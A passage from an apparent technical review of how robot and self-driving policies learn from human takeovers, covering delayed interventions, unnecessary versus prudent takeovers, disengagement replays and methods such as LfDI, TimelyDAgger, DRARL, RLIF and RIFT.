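Zhu and colleagues try to assign the blame more precisely by asking supervisors roughly how late each intervention was. Their method is called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). It assumes that a supervisor has an internal cost c for each of the policy's actions and takes over when the total over a recent window of w steps exceeds an intervention threshold α:

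c(step t − w) + … + c(step t) > α.

Suppose that driving straight carries no penalty before step 0 and a penalty of 0.1 per step from then on. The supervisor takes over when the total exceeds α, which happens at step 5 if α = 0.5 (total 0.6) and at step 25 if α = 2.5 (total 2.6). The penalty for a serious error can exceed either threshold immediately. In this model, a distracted supervisor and a patient one both have a high α, so the method can be used without knowing why an intervention was late.

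People are poor at estimating delays in seconds or steps, so the researchers asked for one of four coarse labels:

1. The policy had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or deviation.
2. The policy had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. The situation was critical, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
4. The car had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

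Supervisors can give these labels in hindsight, even after all the driving is over.

LfDI uses the labels to compare stretches of driving. Suppose stretch X ended in a takeover at level 2, so its total cost was above the level-2 threshold. Stretch Y had no takeover while the supervisor's threshold was at level 1, so its total cost was below the level-1 threshold. X's total cost was therefore higher than Y's. But if the supervisor's threshold during Y was at level 3, Y could have been worse than X without triggering a takeover, so LfDI does not compare them. This is its main advantage over EIL, which treats the absence of a takeover as approval even if the supervisor was barely watching.

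A network learns a cost for each step from many such pairs. If C_X and C_Y are the total costs it gives to the two stretches, the modelled probability that X is the worse one is

P(X worse than Y) = e^(C_X) / (e^(C_X) + e^(C_Y)).

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the step costs to make the known comparisons more probable. Each comparison is between whole stretches, so a single pair doesn't show which steps were at fault. But driving straight with plenty of room ahead also appears in many stretches without a takeover, so its cost should stay low. The cost of driving straight at a nearby van should rise, because that mostly appears in stretches that end in a takeover.

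The researchers found that comparisons alone did not constrain the cost function enough, so they also added random noise to the expert's actions and trained the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. This gives actions far from the expert's a higher cost than actions close to it. The policy then learns to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. At step 0 it has no correction to copy, but the cost function can still discourage it from driving straight.

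### Results with delayed human supervision

People supervised the policy on three simulated driving tasks: a four-lane highway, a roundabout and an unprotected left turn at an intersection. Zhu and colleagues gave them target thresholds that rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. Delays also occurred naturally, with supervisors sometimes failing to react in time, waiting to see whether the car would recover, or taking over too late to prevent a crash.

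On the highway, the aim was to drive as far as possible in 500 steps without crashing or leaving the road. Distance and speed are in the simulator's own units:

| Method | Distance | Share of runs that ended early | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Noise training alone | 381 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| Noise training with ordinary comparisons | 513 | 0.83 | 2.30 |
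| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 2.23 |

EIL produced the fastest policy, but all of its runs ended early. LfDI drove about 20% more slowly than EIL and 5% more slowly than HG-DAgger, but it went much further.

The researchers had trouble choosing a window for EIL, for the same reasons as in the van example, and tried 5 and 30 steps. Labeling everything outside the window as good worked poorly, and so did labeling all 30 steps as bad. In the end they labeled only steps more than 30 before a takeover as good. They attribute EIL's poor result to late interventions, which lead it to rate uninterrupted driving too highly.

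Delay may be only part of the explanation. LfDI without the noise training also failed in 99% of runs and drove even faster, at 3.01. A poorly constrained cost function can therefore produce reckless driving even when the method accounts for delay. EIL also did not collapse on the other tasks. At the roundabout, 30% of its runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger.

The fourth row of the table is a better test of the delay labels. The method in that row used people's direct comparisons of pairs of recorded stretches, with at least as many comparisons as LfDI had interventions. It had the same noise training but no information about delay, and 83% of its runs ended early. LfDI had one other advantage because it also trained on unsupervised runs, with every crash automatically given level 4. Without those runs, LfDI's failure rate was 50%, still well below 83%.

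The gains were smaller elsewhere. At the roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for both EIL and HG-DAgger, and 24% of its runs ended early. At the intersection, it completed about as many runs as HG-DAgger (51% against 52%). There, 40% of its runs ended early, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger, a difference of about one standard deviation. The highway had by far the most training data, with more than 2,200 interventions, and LfDI may need that many to identify which steps were at fault.

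LfDI also depends on the quality of the delay labels. Replacing the supervisors' own labels with the target thresholds raised the highway failure rate from 34% to 58%, which erased nearly half of LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger. This matters because people can be wrong about their own takeovers. In Favaro and colleagues' simulator study, for example, drivers misremembered whether they had braked first.

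On the humanoid robot, where a program stood in for the human, all the methods trained on 150 late interventions. LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for EIL. LfDI recovered roughly 60% of the reward that HG-DAgger lost by training on late interventions instead of prompt ones. Ordinary comparisons did nearly as well, at 3,739, so the result is weak evidence that the delay labels themselves helped. HG-DAgger with prompt interventions still did better than LfDI with late ones, which suggests that teams should reduce delays where they can before trying to correct for them.

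### Intervening too early

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that having the expert take over immediately also wastes data. It studies robot-gated learning in which the expert, once in control, finishes the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying in an unfamiliar pose. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps. The researchers then retrained the same starting policy on the data from each takeover step, always with the same number of expert actions. Success rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately to 78% with a takeover at step 80.

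The robot could already do the early part of the task, so an expert who started at the beginning spent much of the budget on actions it didn't need to learn. Suppose a task takes 150 steps, the difficult grasp occupies steps 80 to 109, and the budget is 4,200 expert actions:

| Takeover | Expert actions per demonstration | Demonstrations | Useful grasping actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 150 | 28 | 840 |
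| Step 80 | 70 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Step 100, after a bad start to the grasp | 70, including 20 to undo the error | 60 | 600 |

The late takeover is as short as the one at step 80, but the expert misses most of the grasp and spends 20 actions repairing the damage. These actions may be useful for teaching recovery. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the share of expert actions that fall within the difficult part of the task and stay close to a reference demonstration. Across methods, this share was usually higher for datasets that produced better policies.

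Their larger comparison also shows how late interventions can make policies worse. They simulated human-gated learning with a rule that called in the expert once a failure had occurred. With equal numbers of expert actions, this produced worse policies than complete demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. On a drawer task with an unfamiliar object pose, policies succeeded 42% of the time when trained on complete demonstrations and 35% when trained on failure-triggered takeovers. Real supervisors often step in before a failure is complete, so the rule may exaggerate how late people are.

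TimelyDAgger monitors features inside the robot's model and requests help when they differ too much from those seen in successful demonstrations. It adjusts this threshold after each intervention. If the expert's first movement reverses what the robot was doing, the request probably came too late, and the next one should come sooner. If the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations, including 66% on the drawer task with the unfamiliar pose.

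In their simulations, Zhao and colleagues used programs instead of human experts and assumed that the programs could finish the task from any takeover point. They also tested a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it into a board. They moved the board away from its training position, so most of the difficulty came at the end. TimelyDAgger again did best, but human-gated learning came second and complete demonstrations last, whereas complete demonstrations had usually beaten human-gated learning in simulation. Most of each complete demonstration covered picking up and passing the cable, which the robot could already do. The robot results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

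The level of danger at which a supervisor intervenes involves a similar trade-off. Spencer and colleagues compared experts with different thresholds in a driving simulation and found that EIL learned best from one in the middle of the range. A very strict expert prevented the mistakes the car needed to learn from, and a very tolerant one gave it almost no corrections. This is consistent with the humanoid experiment, in which the shortest delay worked best, because even the interventions with that delay came after the policy had begun to go wrong. For the van, a takeover at step 3 would show the policy how to make the turn it had just missed, whereas one at step −50 would mostly show it how to drive along an empty road.

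## Telling an unnecessary intervention from a prudent one

If the supervisor takes over at step −50, the van is still nine seconds away, and the policy might have turned in time. An intervention is unnecessary if the policy would have stayed safe without it. This is a counterfactual, so engineers have to estimate what the policy would have done.

They also have to decide what counts as safe and how far ahead to look. Suppose the policy would have passed the van with 5 centimetres to spare. That is safe if safety means avoiding contact, but not if it means keeping half a metre away. If the policy would have hit an oncoming car six seconds later, an estimate that covers only five seconds would miss the crash.

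### Luck, courtesy, rules and limited information

A policy can stay safe by luck. Suppose a human intervened when the policy would have passed a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare, and the cyclist rode straight. The intervention was unnecessary by the definition above. But if one cyclist in 20 wobbles by more than 10 centimetres, the policy will hit one in every 20 cyclists it passes this closely. For training, it is better to estimate how likely harm was with the policy in control, and to call an intervention unnecessary only if that probability was below some limit, which someone has to choose.

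Drivers also intervene out of courtesy. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One said that most of their disengagements came from worry about how the car's creeping would make other drivers feel. If the creeping was harmless, these interventions are false positives as safety labels. They still show that the driver found the behaviour rude, so they could be useful in a log with separate labels for "unsafe" and "unwanted".

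Other interventions enforce a rule. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied trainee remote drivers at the company Vay in Las Vegas. A safety driver in the car took over if the trainee created a potentially unsafe situation, broke a traffic law or departed from an announced manoeuvre. The same instructions would work for a safety driver supervising a policy. A safety driver who takes over because the car is rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction has done the job correctly, even though nobody would have been hurt. Whether that intervention was necessary depends on whether "safe" includes obeying the law. Hans and Adamy classified 183 interventions from video, with categories such as braking too late for a sign and leaving the lane. They kept only cases in which the safety driver had taken over appropriately, so the data can't show how often safety drivers step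 in without good reason.

The hardest case is an intervention that was reasonable given what the driver could see. For example, a driver might take over when a child runs towards the road and then stops at the kerb, with no way of knowing that the policy had already planned to brake. One of Nordhoff's interviewees took over in a turn, and his passenger said, "Yeah, it would have turned, but it looked scary." Nordhoff accepts that some of these disengagements may have been unnecessary, since it is unclear whether the car would have crashed.

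Whether an intervention was necessary and whether it was reasonable are therefore separate questions:

| Situation | Necessary in hindsight? | Reasonable as a safety measure at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps heading for the parked van | Yes | Yes |
| A child runs to the kerb and stops | No | Yes |
| A driver wants to enjoy an empty mountain road | No | No |
| A driver knocks the wheel by accident, just before a failure nobody saw coming | Yes | No |

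A training method that depends on whether the policy was failing requires the middle column, while a manager assessing a safety driver's performance should use the last column.

### Why a good supervisor is often wrong in hindsight

An intervention is reasonable if the expected harm of waiting exceeds the cost of acting. Let q be the chance of a crash if the policy stays in control, and let R again be the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless intervention. Acting is better when

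q > 1/(1 + R).

The cautious supervisor from earlier, for whom a miss is 24 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, should act whenever the chance of a crash is above 4%. When the chance is just above 4%, about 96 out of 100 interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Even a supervisor with perfect judgement will make unnecessary interventions. If they always know the true odds and take over as soon as the chance of a crash reaches 20%, four out of five takeovers will be unnecessary. When 10 in every 1,000 passes would end in a crash and the danger always builds up gradually, this supervisor will take over 50 times, preventing all 10 crashes and interrupting 40 passes that would have ended safely.

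Language-model researchers have formalised the same trade-off. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that steps in while a model is writing if the estimated chance of a safe answer drops below a cut-off. An intervention is unnecessary if the answer would have been safe anyway. The paper treats this as a Type I error, the statistical term for rejecting a true hypothesis, and proves a limit on the share of safe answers that the filter changes. A higher cut-off makes the output safer but causes more unnecessary interventions. The proof assumes that the estimated chances are exactly right, so in practice the method calibrates the cut-off on answers known to be safe. Researchers can check an intervention by letting the model continue from the same point without the filter, but engineers can't put a car back on the same street with the same pedestrians,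 so they use simulation.

### Replaying disengagements in simulation

Google's first disengagement report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed 69 cases in which a test driver had taken over for safety reasons. When Google replayed these cases in simulation without the takeover, 13 ended in contact with another object. Google counted the other 56 as significant for safety too, because the replays showed behaviour that could have caused contact in other circumstances. If a takeover is necessary only when it prevents contact, about four in five of these were unnecessary.

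Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later published a much larger analysis. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. It counts 47 contacts, including very minor ones, of which 20 happened on the road and 27 only in simulation. The paper lists 18 actual and 29 simulated outcomes because two of the real contacts were more severe in simulation, and it classes them as simulated. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe injuries. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation.

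Waymo's count includes every time automated driving was switched off, and Schwall and colleagues write that only a tiny fraction of these disengagements were for safety, so it doesn't follow that 99.9% of Waymo's safety interventions were needless. The 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements. Google's 19% comes from safety-related takeovers alone, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that operators became more cautious or that the cars became safer.

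Waymo's replays work as follows:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It runs the software that was on the car that day, using the recorded sensor data.
2. The simulated car drives on for a few seconds while all the other road users repeat their recorded movements.
3. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded movement. It brakes or swerves after a delay.
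4. If the two still touch, the replay counts as a contact, and the researchers estimate its severity.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian waiting near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In a simple replay, the policy keeps slowing and the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

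In the published results, the model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary. Suppose the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to brake, a typical driver needs 1 second, and one driver in ten needs more than 1.5. A hundred replays with the typical driver would produce no contacts, but about ten in a hundred real drivers would hit the car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might never have happened, and that some replays without contact might have ended in a crash if the other person had been distracted. They suggest that assigning probabilities to the outcomes could improve the method, which would also deal with near misses where only luck prevented a crash.

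Whether an intervention counts as necessary can depend on how researchers assume other people would have behaved. In one replay, a car comes towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The simulated Waymo brakes to a stop, and the other car hits it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not react. If they had assumed an alert driver, the replay might have ended without a collision, and the operator's takeover would then have counted as unnecessary.

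A necessary intervention also doesn't prove that the policy made a mistake. Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved an error or a traffic violation by someone else. In four replays, another driver tried to pass the Waymo on the right while it was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. The takeover correctly marks these situations as dangerous, but it would be harsh to label everything the policy did beforehand as bad. However, behaviour that seems merely awkward can contribute to a collision. In three contacts, two of them simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo that had just stopped, and Schwall and colleagues say that the car may have stopped in a way these people didn't expect.

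### Why drivers switch automation off

Replays take a lot of resources, and many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, so it would help to know the driver's reason. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of users, found that 76% disengage when they don't trust the car and 68% when driving is fun. In the Porsche commuting study described earlier, more than half of interventions came from personal preference.

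Nordhoff sorted the interviewees' reasons into 35 categories and used a program to count mentions of each. Turning situations had 186 mentions, objects and events on the road 149, and anticipated failure of the automation 138. Passengers' discomfort had 28, enjoyment of manual driving 17 and avoiding other drivers' anger 12. These are mentions in conversation, so they don't show how often people took over for each reason. The program counted a reason only when certain words appeared within ten words of a term for disengaging, and it missed some cases. It found only two mentions of embarrassment, even though a category needed at least five respondents to qualify. The interviewees were also mostly men recruited from online Tesla communities. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, an earlier version of the study, suggest that drivers judge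 how passengers and other road users feel about the car and may disengage on their behalf. An engineer would have trouble recognising such a reason from speeds and distances.

Some reasons for a takeover are easier to see on video. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers for their main analysis. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop for a light or sign that the system couldn't handle. But a planned takeover can be necessary. If the system can't recognise red lights, the driver has to take over at every one. Ansar and Farooq also acknowledge that a takeover can be mandatory even when the system hasn't requested it.

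Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 43% of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. A replay based only on those signals could show no collision and wrongly classify the takeover as unnecessary.

Better records would help distinguish unnecessary interventions from prudent ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that logs preserve what triggered the takeover, what the policy proposed to do, what the human did and the purpose of the correction. The policy's proposed action is especially useful because it may show that the car was already about to brake for a child at the kerb when the human took over.

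### Looking for a reason automatically

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer from the log whether a disengagement had a reason. It starts from 2,843 disengagements of self-driving taxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. The method looks for another road user who did something the policy had rarely or never encountered in training. If it finds none, it classifies the disengagement as "casual" and does not change the policy.

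The method identifies unusual behaviour by predicting where each nearby road user could be one second later. A neural network trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions, and the method fits a probability distribution to them. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unusual. The method checks the recording leading up to the disengagement and takes the first unusual moment as the point where the reason for the disengagement began. This could be when a pedestrian who seemed likely to give way suddenly speeds up.

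The researchers tested the method on 2,400 moments sampled from normal driving, treating each as if a driver had casually taken over without a reason. It correctly classified 2,221 of them (92.5%) as casual. Errors fell to seven when the researchers assumed that only road users within 20 metres could matter. Real casual takeovers, however, may happen in busier or stranger scenes. In another test, a simulated driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the car's perception system had overlooked. The method found no reason related to the driving policy in 568 of 600 moments (94.7%). Those takeovers were necessary even though the method set them aside, because the fault lay elsewhere in the car.

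Zhou and colleagues then trained a driving policy in a simulator on fewer than 5% of the reconstructed disengagements. In some training runs, the road users who caused the disengagement repeated their recorded behaviour. In others they could react to the car, which gave the policy more varied practice. The table compares DRARL with training on plain replays and with a version that picked at random the moment when the reason for the disengagement began. In runs that ended with neither a collision nor a successful pass, the car got stuck.

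| Training | Person rushing across: collided / stuck / passed | Car cutting in: collided / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replays | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Random start of the reason | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

Finding the right moment to start from clearly helps. Starting from the disengagement itself produced almost no improvement, because the mistake had usually already happened by then. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that their method prevents excessive caution, which holds in comparison with a random starting point, but the car still got stuck in more than one run in eight. It never got stuck with plain replays.

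The comparison doesn't measure the value of discarding casual takeovers, because all three policies trained on cases with a real reason. The method could also discard important takeovers. The parked van from the earlier example behaves as parked vans normally do, so DRARL would probably classify the driver's takeover as casual even if the policy were driving straight at the van.

DRARL would often keep prudent but unnecessary takeovers, because someone else's unusual movement prompts many of them. If a pedestrian dashes to the kerb and stops, DRARL may well find a reason for the takeover even though the policy would have braked. The method is therefore better suited to identifying whether a takeover had a visible cause than whether it was necessary.

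### The case for intervening early

A needless takeover usually interrupts automated driving for only a few seconds, but missing a necessary one can kill someone. Unlike the company and the operator, that person may never have agreed to take part in the test. The woman whom Uber's car killed in Tempe was just crossing the road. It is hard to justify exposing people like her to extra risk so that engineers can get cleaner labels.

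Operators also can't wait until they are sure an intervention is necessary. At 50 km/h on the wet road from earlier, the car needs 24 metres to stop. It travels another 14 metres if the operator takes 1 second to reach the brake, so the operator must decide to act at least 38 metres from the van. The policy could still brake at 25 metres and stop in time, but an operator who waits to see whether it does will be too late to stop before the van. If the policy sometimes brakes late but safely, a competent operator will interrupt some of those runs.

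Taking control also doesn't end the danger immediately, so an operator who waits for the last safe moment leaves no time for the situation to resolve. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, and calculated the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The situation took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of the cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

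Companies train their operators to be cautious. Waymo teaches them defensive driving, and Schwall and colleagues describe cautious disengagements as a way to reduce the risk of a collision during testing. At Vay, the safety driver takes over if a situation is even potentially unsafe. Operators who follow such instructions will often take over when it seems unnecessary in a replay, and it would be unfair to treat these takeovers as mistakes.

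Early takeovers can cause harm. Most participants in the simulated S-bend drifted out of their lane after taking control, and an operator who brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. But two of the real contacts in Waymo's data happened after the operator had taken over, and the replays indicated that both would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. The argument for stepping in early is strong as long as operators can take control smoothly.

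### What early intervention costs in labels

Suppose a self-driving car passes parked vehicles 1,000 times, and its driving policy needs help 10 times. The supervisor takes over in 9 of those 10 cases, but also in 50 of the 990 safe passes. This supervisor is good, catching 90% of the dangers and leaving about 95% of the safe passes alone. But only 9 of the 59 takeovers, or about 15%, respond to real danger.

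| | Policy needed help | Policy would have stayed safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor took over | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Supervisor did not take over | 1 | 940 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The low figure comes mainly from the base rate, which is the share of passes that need help at all. If h is the share of dangerous passes the supervisor catches, f the share of sound passes they interrupt and p the base rate, then

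share of takeovers that mark danger = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)].

With the same supervisor and a worse policy that needs help in 100 of 1,000 passes, 66% of interventions are necessary. If a better policy needs help in only 1 of 1,000 passes, less than 2% are necessary. The share falls because the policy needs help less often, even though the supervisor's attention and threshold stay the same.

A takeover is still informative, because it raises the chance that the policy was failing from 1% to 15%. A method would use it correctly by treating it as a 15% chance of danger. If the method treats danger as certain, it is wrong about 50 of the 59 passes, and those false positives may teach the policy to be too cautious.

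The team could ask the supervisor to step in less readily. In the signal detection model, this supervisor has a sensitivity of about 2.9. Raising the threshold until half of the takeovers are for real danger would reduce the needless ones from 50 to about 7, but the supervisor would then catch about 7 of the 10 dangers, not 9. Avoiding 43 interruptions while missing roughly two more dangers is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 19 times as bad as a needless takeover, which is very hard to defend with pedestrians nearby.

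It makes more sense to let the supervisor act early and sort the takeovers afterwards. Suppose a replay correctly classifies nine out of ten necessary takeovers and nine out of ten unnecessary ones. Of the 59 takeovers, it would keep about 8 that mark real danger and 5 that don't, raising the share that mark real danger from 15% to 62%. It would also discard about one real danger, so engineers should look carefully at cases where the replay shows a near miss.

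## Whether cautious supervisors produce cautious policies

In the last example, 50 of the supervisor's 59 takeovers interrupted safe driving. A car trained on such takeovers might become timid and stop behind parked vans that it could easily pass. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The supervisor often intervenes when the policy would have stayed safe.
2. Training treats each intervention as evidence against what the policy was doing.
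3. Nothing else in training outweighs that evidence.

If all three premises hold, the policy acquires learned caution, meaning it slows, stops, waits or gives way more readily when nobody is supervising. The first premise is true even of good supervisors, but the other two depend on the training method. Intervention labels can also make a policy less cautious, as when late labels made EIL's highway policy fast and unsafe.

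### Copying timid corrections

The second premise is false for methods that only imitate corrections, such as HG-DAgger. If the driver takes over unnecessarily but then passes the van normally, the policy only gets another example of passing a van.

Timid corrections, however, can be overrepresented in the training data. Suppose a car approaches 100 parked vans and would pass all of them safely. The supervisor lets it pass 70, but takes over at the other 30, brakes and waits behind the van. HG-DAgger stores the 30 examples of braking and none of the 70 passes. If the original demonstrations include 20 passes in similar situations, 30 of the 50 training examples for these situations (60%) show braking, although the car braked in only 30% of the approaches.

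Intervention Weighted Regression would keep the 70 passes, but it gives the human's steps half of the weight, so braking could still make up as much as half of the training. π∗0.6 would label the braking as positive because a human did it. Methods that directly imitate real drivers' interventions face the same risk, since a worried driver may simply brake.

### Turning interventions into penalties

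The second premise does hold for *RLIF*, which gives the policy a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to minimize interventions, so the corrections don't have to be good. If a driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the policy can learn to avoid the situation instead of copying the braking.

RLIF relies on the timing of interventions instead. Its theoretical analysis assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the policy acts badly, and that an expert would not intervene if the policy did the task the way the expert would. A supervisor violates the second assumption by grabbing the wheel when the car passes a van just as they would have.

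Suppose that 30% of passes at normal speed draw an intervention, each intervention costs 1, and waiting behind the van costs nothing. The car can also pass slowly, which draws an intervention 10% of the time. The table shows the average score for each behaviour, depending on how much reward the car earns for getting past:

| Behaviour | Intervention rate | Passing earns 0 | Passing earns 0.25 | Passing earns 1 |
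|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at normal speed | 30% | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Pass slowly | 10% | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If passing earns nothing, waiting has the highest score and the policy waits forever. If the only choices are waiting and passing at normal speed, the policy passes once passing earns more than 0.3. In general, passing must earn more than the intervention rate times the penalty. The supervisor from the previous section interrupted 59 of 1,000 passes, so a reward just over 0.059 would be enough for that car to pass.

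A reward for getting past the van prevents freezing but not slow driving. Passing slowly is better than passing at normal speed by 0.2 in every column, so the policy will drive slowly unless the penalty for lost time is greater than 0.2.

Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards and penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, delaying the pass by 10 seconds reduces the expected discounted penalty from 0.3 to 0.11. If passing earns no reward, the car scores better by delaying, even if it must pass eventually. Once a policy always waits, its logs contain no new passes, so they provide no evidence of whether the supervisor has become more relaxed about passing.

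### When waiting also draws interventions

The example assumes that the supervisor never takes over when the car waits. If the supervisor instead gets impatient and takes over in half of the cases where the car stays behind the van, the average penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 0.3 for passing at normal speed. The car then learns to pass from the penalties alone.

Many supervisors object to inaction. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising robot arms tended to take over when progress stalled, so they would soon intervene if an arm froze. Most of the Porsche commuters' preference-based speed changes on straight roads were increases. Whether supervisors teach caution therefore depends less on how many unnecessary interventions they make than on whether they object more often to action than to inaction.

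The simulations in *RLIF* usually penalized inaction. A simulated supervisor intervened about 95% of the time when the expert's action was sufficiently better than the policy's, and about 5% of the time otherwise. A walking robot that stood still would have drawn constant interventions. On the walking task, where a strong reference expert scores 100, RLIF averaged 104 with this supervisor and 67 with random interventions.

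RLIF's performance depended heavily on how well the supervisor judged when to intervene. In one walking test, the expert supplying the corrections scored only about 20. RLIF still reached 103 when a strong reference policy determined when to intervene, but only 67 with a mediocre reference and 34 with a poor one.

RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human operator. After about 20 minutes of training, it inserted a peg in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded in 95% of trials. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator intervened when the policy seemed to be doing badly, so the operator would probably have intervened here too if the robot had frozen.

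RLIF did much worse when four people supervised simulated robots in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, failing to learn within the allotted number of steps. This doesn't show that its policies were too cautious, because a method can fail to learn in so few steps for many reasons.

Q-OIL rewards the human's actions instead of penalising the robot's. On three real-robot tasks with one supervisor, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The reward has less influence as interventions become rarer, so the supervisor's early habits don't necessarily shape the final policy. But if the supervisor usually corrects the robot by stopping and waiting, Q-OIL rewards those actions.

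### Many policies avoid interventions

The most detailed analysis of what happens when a policy learns only to avoid interventions comes from Pronovost and colleagues. They describe each policy by d(s, a), which is how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor then intervenes, the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions.

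The possible values of d form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The intervention rate is a weighted sum, so the policies with the lowest rate form one face of this solid. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, that face is a single point, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, the face is huge and includes both policies that do the task perfectly and policies that do nothing useful.

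Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative if the policies on this face differ little in how well they do the task. They also prove that no rule for choosing among these policies works for every task. If two patterns of behaviour avoid interventions equally well, any fixed rule will choose the wrong one for some goal. The training method therefore needs other information about the goal.

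One example is a simulated spacecraft that has to settle on a landing pad. The supervisor presses an emergency stop if the craft descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground. In another task, a simulated two-legged animal has to run, but RLIF's policy made it bounce up and down while moving slowly forward.

### Keeping the prior policy's influence

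Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, gets its extra information from the prior policy. This is the policy as it stood before training on interventions, and it usually comes from imitating demonstrations. RIFT maximises the expected value of

the sum over steps t of γᵗ × [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × D(π, π₀)].

Here γ is the discount factor, and D(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in state sₜ are from the prior policy's. The weight ω sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the prior. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior, and has a lower one whenever possible. As ω approaches zero, the prior only affects the choice between policies with equally few interventions.

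A tie-breaker would not get the car to pass the van, because waiting leads to fewer interventions than passing. Suppose the prior policy passes 90% of the time, the car makes a single choice, and passing carries an expected penalty of 0.3. RIFT multiplies the prior odds of 9 to 1 by e^(−0.3/ω). The new policy passes 87% of the time if ω = 1, 31% if ω = 0.1, and practically never if ω = 0.01.

Most tasks involve many choices, which strengthens the prior's influence. In the lander experiments, ω was only 0.001, but the researchers represented the prior as a very narrow bell curve around its preferred action. Moving a control one unit from that action, on a scale from −1 to 1, therefore carried a penalty of 0.2 at every step, while an intervention carried a single penalty of 1. With the same settings, a car that waited for 50 steps by holding one control half a unit from the prior's choice would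 accumulate a penalty of 50 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 2.5, ignoring discounting. It would therefore do better to pass the van and risk the intervention penalty.

This protection depends on the quality of the prior. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior policy only to avoid interventions. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. Similarly, if the prior already waits behind parked vans, RIFT gives it no incentive to pass them.

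### Late, false and missed interventions

Pronovost and colleagues also tested how errors by the supervisor affect both methods on the lander task. Their simulated supervisor normally intervened when the estimated value of the policy's action fell too far below that of the best one. They then made it intervene late, raise false alarms at random or miss cases in which it should have intervened. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points:

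| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% ± 16 | 99% ± 0 |
| 8 steps late | 27% ± 25 | 100% ± 0 |
| 20 steps late | 35% ± 27 | 99% ± 0 |
| 32 steps late | 1% ± 2 | 99% ± 0 |
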